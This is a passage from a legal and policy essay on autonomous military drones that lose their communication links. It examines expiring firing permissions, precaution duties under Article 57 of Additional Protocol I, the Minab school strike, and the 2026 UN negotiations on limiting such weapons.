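Burak Oktenli raises this objection to his own proposal in his Modern War Institute article on how weapons should regain lost permissions. He replies that the enemy is attacking sensors and communications anyway, and that a weapon whose permissions stay unchanged is still jammed but can use force on poorer evidence. He says designers should instead give it a "degraded-mode floor", a set of useful tasks it can still do when it may no longer fire. It could go on navigating, sensing, tracking a target, moving to a better position, relaying data or returning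 to a set area. Oktenli would also let it attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, while others would need fresh confirmation from outside.

This makes jamming less rewarding, because the launcher's crew can no longer assume that a silent drone is harmless. If the drone can carry a picture out of the jammed area, artillery may strike a few minutes later. The unarmed tasks raise p, the chance of a second attempt in the break-even rule.

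They raise it only if the information gets out in time and another weapon is within reach. If jamming covers the whole district and the launcher leaves after ten minutes, the drone's pictures will arrive too late and the enemy will have its safe area. Oktenli doesn't estimate how often that would happen or how many targets would escape.

His exception for well-identified targets also leaves a gap, because sensors that agree a target is a rocket launcher still can't detect a new ban on firing in the area. The exception would be safer if it covered only targets in surroundings that rarely change, such as warships far out at sea.

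How much a firing restriction harms the mission depends heavily on the size of the jammed area. A drone that loses permission to fire the moment its link drops can't attack anything inside a 300-metre jammed area, so even a cheap portable jammer would protect a launcher. If the permission lasted one minute, the drone could cross that area and strike with time to spare. If one relevant change happens per day, the chance of it falling within that minute is only 0.07%. For small jammers, the objection is therefore a strong reason to reject an instant ban on firing, but not a short expiry time.

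Jamming that covers a town for hours is harder to deal with. If permission to strike expires soon enough to protect the hospital at 10:00, the vehicle will also not be allowed to strike a launcher that appears at 11:00. The commander can look for another way to hit the launcher, attack the source of the jamming or accept that the launcher will escape.

Jajcay noticed that when enemy jammers were on, the enemy's own drones could not fly either. An army that jams a whole district to protect its launchers may therefore have to do without its own drones there. Short bursts of jamming disrupt those drones less, and Oktenli notes that they can also take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. Such bursts are much less useful against a vehicle whose permission survives brief interruptions.

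Unarmed tasks are a poor substitute for firing when troops are under attack. A drone that has lost permission to fire can film an assault on a platoon and relay its position, but if no other weapon is close enough to help, the platoon has lost its protection at a moment the enemy chose. Because V is so high and there is no second chance, the break-even rule favours letting the drone keep firing at attackers it can identify by itself, even through hours of jamming.

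## What the law requires when a weapon cannot be recalled

A shot that passes the break-even test can still be unlawful. The rules that matter most for a drone with stale limits are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It creates three relevant duties:

- In all military operations, armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects.
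- People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, as a hospital does.
- The attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations such as whether a weapon would survive. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) treats this as a test of what a reasonable attacker would do. If a scout drone is available and would measurably improve identification of the target, the commander has to use it, unless the risk to the drone is out of proportion to that improvement.

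More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China and every NATO member except the United States and Türkiye. Israel, Iran and India have not joined either. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, regard Article 57 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. They cite the US naval services' legal handbook in support, both for constant care and for the meaning of "feasible". The United States and its allies therefore differ less on these duties than the list of parties suggests.

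The law also permits some strikes that the limits stored in a drone's memory forbid. A rocket launcher 200 metres from a hospital remains a lawful target, and firing at it inside a 500-metre no-fire area around the hospital would break an order but not necessarily a treaty. The strike may well be lawful if the drone's warhead is dangerous only within 20 metres, but it becomes legally problematic if the blast could reach the patients.

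### When the news reaches headquarters but not the weapon

Suppose the invented drone carries a warhead that large. Staff know about the hospital by 10:10 but cannot reach the drone, and it fires at 11:00. Has the attacker breached the duty to cancel the attack, or was its duty to plan for this before launch?

Schmitt and Thurnher's argument points to the second answer. They hold that people still make the legal judgements about an autonomous weapon, but make them earlier, when they program it and order it into battle. The test is whether the commander's decision to use the weapon was reasonable. The time since the weapon was last programmed matters a great deal in that test, because the risk of results the commander did not anticipate grows with it. For example, staff may have set the weapon's parameters by studying how people normally move around an area, and those habits change. Schmitt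 and Thurnher want commanders to recognise that, under water or where jamming is common, launch will probably be their last chance to exercise judgement.

On this reading, an investigator would mostly ask what staff knew at 06:00. If they expected jamming and knew that a field hospital was likely to retreat into the district, permission to attack any launcher until noon would be hard to defend. If they could have foreseen neither, the strike might not have broken the law, even if its results were disastrous.

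The stricter reading starts from the treaty's wording, which limits the duty to verify a target to what is feasible but puts no such limit on the duty to cancel. The duty to cancel applies once the problem "becomes apparent", and by 10:10 it was apparent to the staff at headquarters. The attack still went ahead, so on this reading the attacker is in breach, however careful the launch was. This reading is attractive because it stops an army from escaping the duty to cancel by buying weapons that it cannot call back.

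The strict reading appears to have no prominent defender in quite this form. Jonathan Herbach, whom Schmitt and Thurnher quote and dispute, comes closest. He argued that the duty of precaution would rule out fielding autonomous combat robots at all, because nobody could judge the chances of avoiding civilian harm. Another critic, Markus Wagner, thought such weapons would be lawful only in the rarest circumstances. Both object to the decision to use the weapon, so they too are arguing about what the attacker must do before launch, although they ask for much more.

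The planning reading is more convincing. Taken literally, the strict reading would mean that an artillery crew broke the law if an observer saw a child run into the road while their shell was in the air. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law also words the duty less strictly than the treaty does, requiring parties to do everything feasible to cancel an attack.

The planning reading still limits which weapons an army may use. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that an attacker must choose the means likely to harm civilians least, if it can do so without losing military advantage. A commander would have to use a drone steered through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot cut off, if it could destroy the same launcher with less expected harm to civilians and no greater risk to its crew.

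At 10:10, "everything feasible" still includes trying other frequencies, sending a second drone to relay the update and telephoning the hospital. Article 57 separately requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Telling the hospital that an unreachable drone may attack nearby launchers until noon would at least let its staff move patients away from the windows. A headquarters that only filed the update would probably be in breach on either reading.

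Deciding when the attack begins is also difficult. If a cruise missile is aimed at one building, the attack naturally seems to start at launch. But a drone may circle all morning and find nothing, so each shot it takes could count as a separate attack. The attacker would then have to verify the target of the 11:00 shot, even though the last person to think about the area did so hours earlier, without knowing that this launcher existed. If an operator had instead picked the launcher at 07:50, someone would at least have checked the target once. The law is therefore harder to satisfy for a long hunt than for a delayed shot at a known target, even when the two drones carry equally old data.

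### Old data and feasible checks at Minab

The Minab school strike raises the same question about verification, although no link was lost. Within a month of the strike, *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) argued that the law of armed conflict requires learning and reform to prevent the next such failure. In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined whether the available evidence establishes a violation of that law. The answer depends largely on which checks were feasible before launch.

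The case for a breach is strong if the press reports are right. The building could not move, it had looked like a school for about ten years, and the attackers chose the day the war began. Somebody inside the military had reportedly noticed the problem. A 2015 US instruction called for the imagery behind collateral damage estimates to be no more than 90 days old, which suggests the armed forces regarded recent imagery as a practical requirement.

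A defence lawyer would point to the number of targets that staff had to prepare, and to how much the law expects attackers to know. Schmitt and Thurnher quote a British manual under which attackers must consider information from all sources "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". An analyst's doubts in one computer system may not have been reasonably available to an officer working in another. That is a better excuse for the officer than for the state, which built both systems. What the officer knew also matters for criminal liability, since the war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, while a state can breach its duty to take precautions through carelessness alone.

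Additional Protocol I requires attackers, in case of doubt, to presume that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is not serving the enemy. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, lawyers disagree about whether this presumption is customary law. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the treaty. The presumption also does little when a planner has no doubt because the database wrongly lists a school as a military base.

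For a vehicle out of contact, this argument applies to the data loaded before take-off. Jamming explains why the drone in the example lacked the 10:10 update at 11:00, but it would not explain why the drone took off with the previous evening's file if a newer one was ready and took five minutes to load. Warnings held elsewhere in the same military also count, at least against the state. The argument does not apply to the hospital's move, because no check at 06:00 could have found a hospital that arrived at 10:00.

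### Limits on time and area

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants new rules to cover that gap. Its 2021 position on autonomous weapons called for limits on how long they operate, over what area and at what scale, so that people can exercise judgement over a specific attack. It also called for supervision by people who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

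The ICRC (2026) added detail in an August working paper, which calls for a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are inherently military, such as tanks or rocket launchers. A school that soldiers have occupied is a military objective only because of how they are using it, so an autonomous weapon could not attack it. This restriction would remove some of the danger of old data, because a rocket launcher will still be inherently military three hours later, whereas soldiers can leave a school in ten minutes. The patients next to the launcher would still need other protection.

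A limit on how long a weapon may operate caps the age of its copy of the data only if the data's age at launch is also limited. If a weapon may operate for two hours and its data were correct at take-off, the copy can never be more than two hours old. With one relevant change a day, the chance of having missed one stays below 8%. If the data were already 12 hours old at take-off, the same two-hour limit allows a 14-hour-old copy and a 44% chance of a missed change, with most of that risk coming from the data's age at take-off.

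Limits on area work less directly. If new no-fire circles appear at random, confining a drone to a quarter of the district doesn't lower the chance that one covers the launcher it has found. But staff can check five square kilometres far more thoroughly than twenty before launch, and they can choose the five where hospitals and patrols are least likely to appear. They also have fewer people to warn if the link fails.

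### The UN talks at the end of 2026

No treaty yet contains such limits. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where 128 states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. Seven states, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules in November 2026. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language.

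Governments can work from a report that their expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025), contains detailed measures on duration, area and deactivation, which the table applies to the invented drone.

| What states should do under the December 2025 draft | Effect on the invented drone |
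|---|---|
| Limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Staff must set limits, but could choose six hours and the whole district |
| Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without a person | The drone may not extend its own permission or follow a launcher into another district to attack it |
| Ensure timely deactivation and/or self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | A timer is enough, and nobody needs to be able to reach the drone |
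| Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects | The launcher qualifies, even beside a hospital |

The "and/or" in the third row allows a state to field a weapon that nobody can recall, provided the weapon can stop itself. The draft sets no limit in minutes or kilometres, and these measures are only things that states "should" do. A firmer provision would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. This is close to Schmitt and Thurnher's test, and could cover a drone sent to hunt for six hours in a town that is changing hands.

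Under an existing protocol to the same convention, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must disable nearly all the rest within 120 days. This is a precedent for setting a legally binding expiry time on weapons that cannot be recalled, although periods this long would not protect a hospital that moved this morning.

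The group kept revising its text after December. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists further drafts from June, July and 3 September, so the final wording may differ from the table. Some limit on duration probably survived, because the group's 2023 report already included one, and on 3 September the chair described part of the paragraph on control measures as essentially in line with that report (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). But Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Russia said at the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for any additional restrictions, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

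The definition of an autonomous weapon will determine which drones any future limits cover. Shortly before the report's adoption, the chair said the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. Much as US policy does, he also distinguished between a group of targets that planners have identified themselves and a category from which the system chooses. A drone that can attack only the launcher its operator picked would therefore probably fall outside the definition, although its limits become outdated just as quickly. A drone that can also hunt for launchers by itself would be covered, even when an operator chose the target.

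### Partners with different rules

At the same session, Türkiye stated for the record that the obligations in the text bind each state only to the extent of its existing duties, and that references to human control do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Two allies that accept the same document can therefore have different legal duties when fighting in the same town.

Their rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may use force, can differ even more, because governments often set them more strictly than the law requires. Suppose one coalition partner allows strikes as close as 500 metres to a hospital and another requires at least a kilometre. If control of a drone passes from the first to the second in mid-flight, the onboard copy needs both distances and a rule for choosing between them. When deciding whether to fire, the drone can apply the stricter limit. Applying the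 stricter rule becomes a problem when the second partner's troops are under attack and the first partner's rules don't let its drones defend them.

A coalition also adds another point where an update can be delayed. In the invented example, the field hospital might belong to an ally, which lists the school in its own system at 10:05 and emails the drone's headquarters, where someone opens the message at 10:50. Even with a perfect link, only ten minutes would then remain for approval and delivery. Secrecy can add further delay if the ally will not share the file that explains why a place is off limits. Sharing only a no-fire circle, without the reason for it, would protect the place and reveal much less.

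The drone should also record the age of each partner's data separately, because a single time stamp could hide the fact that one partner's list is older than the others. Before launch, commanders could require a fresh list from every partner with people in the district, and keep the drone out of a partner's areas if that partner hasn't sent one.

The law is less clear on whether an attacker must take account of what its ally knows. If the partners have agreed to exchange no-strike lists, an entry in the ally's system is arguably information "reasonably available" to the attacker, and failing to check it resembles the failure at Minab. Without such an agreement, the argument is weaker. If a partner tightens its rules of engagement after the link drops, its drone may keep making strikes that its own government has forbidden, without breaking the law of armed conflict.

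### Which rules for lost links survive

Lawyers can examine a lost-link rule before anyone uses it. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review the legality of new weapons, and the United States does so as a matter of policy before formal development and again before fielding. Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes monitoring software that keeps an autonomous aircraft within tested limits and otherwise switches it to a fallback mode or returns control to a person. Jamming and interchangeable software both make such behaviour harder to validate. In April 2026, control of one test aircraft passed between three companies' autonomy programs during a three-hour flight. If each program responded differently to a lost link, reviewers would have to examine all three. Schmitt and Thurnher think that any significant modification needs a new review, and lengthening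 a firing permission from 30 minutes to four hours ought to count as one.

The law has no rule specifically about lost links. A reasonable commander could adopt restriction, carrying on or expiring permissions in the right setting, though some versions of each are unlawful.

Continuing under the last orders is easiest to defend for short flights, for targets that a person has recently checked and for places where little changes, such as a remote stretch of seabed. An open-ended hunt through a town is very hard to defend if staff expect jamming and expect civilians to move around.

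A restrictive default may still create legal problems, even though a drone that holds its fire attacks nobody. The duty of constant care covers all military operations, including how a vehicle moves, so a routine that made every drone land as soon as it lost contact, even in a crowded street, could breach that duty. The restriction can also affect the choice of weapon. If it leads the commander to shell the launcher, and the shells are likely to kill more civilians than the drone would have, the commander needs a good reason for not using the drone.

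Permissions that expire in steps fit Schmitt and Thurnher's reasoning most closely, because both rest on the idea that a human decision loses force over time. But a timer doesn't guarantee legality. A four-hour limit could be unlawful in a district where a hospital is looking for a new building, and even a commander who chose 30 minutes might have to explain to an investigator why the limit wasn't ten. Nor does an unexpired permission excuse anyone from a check that was feasible before launch.
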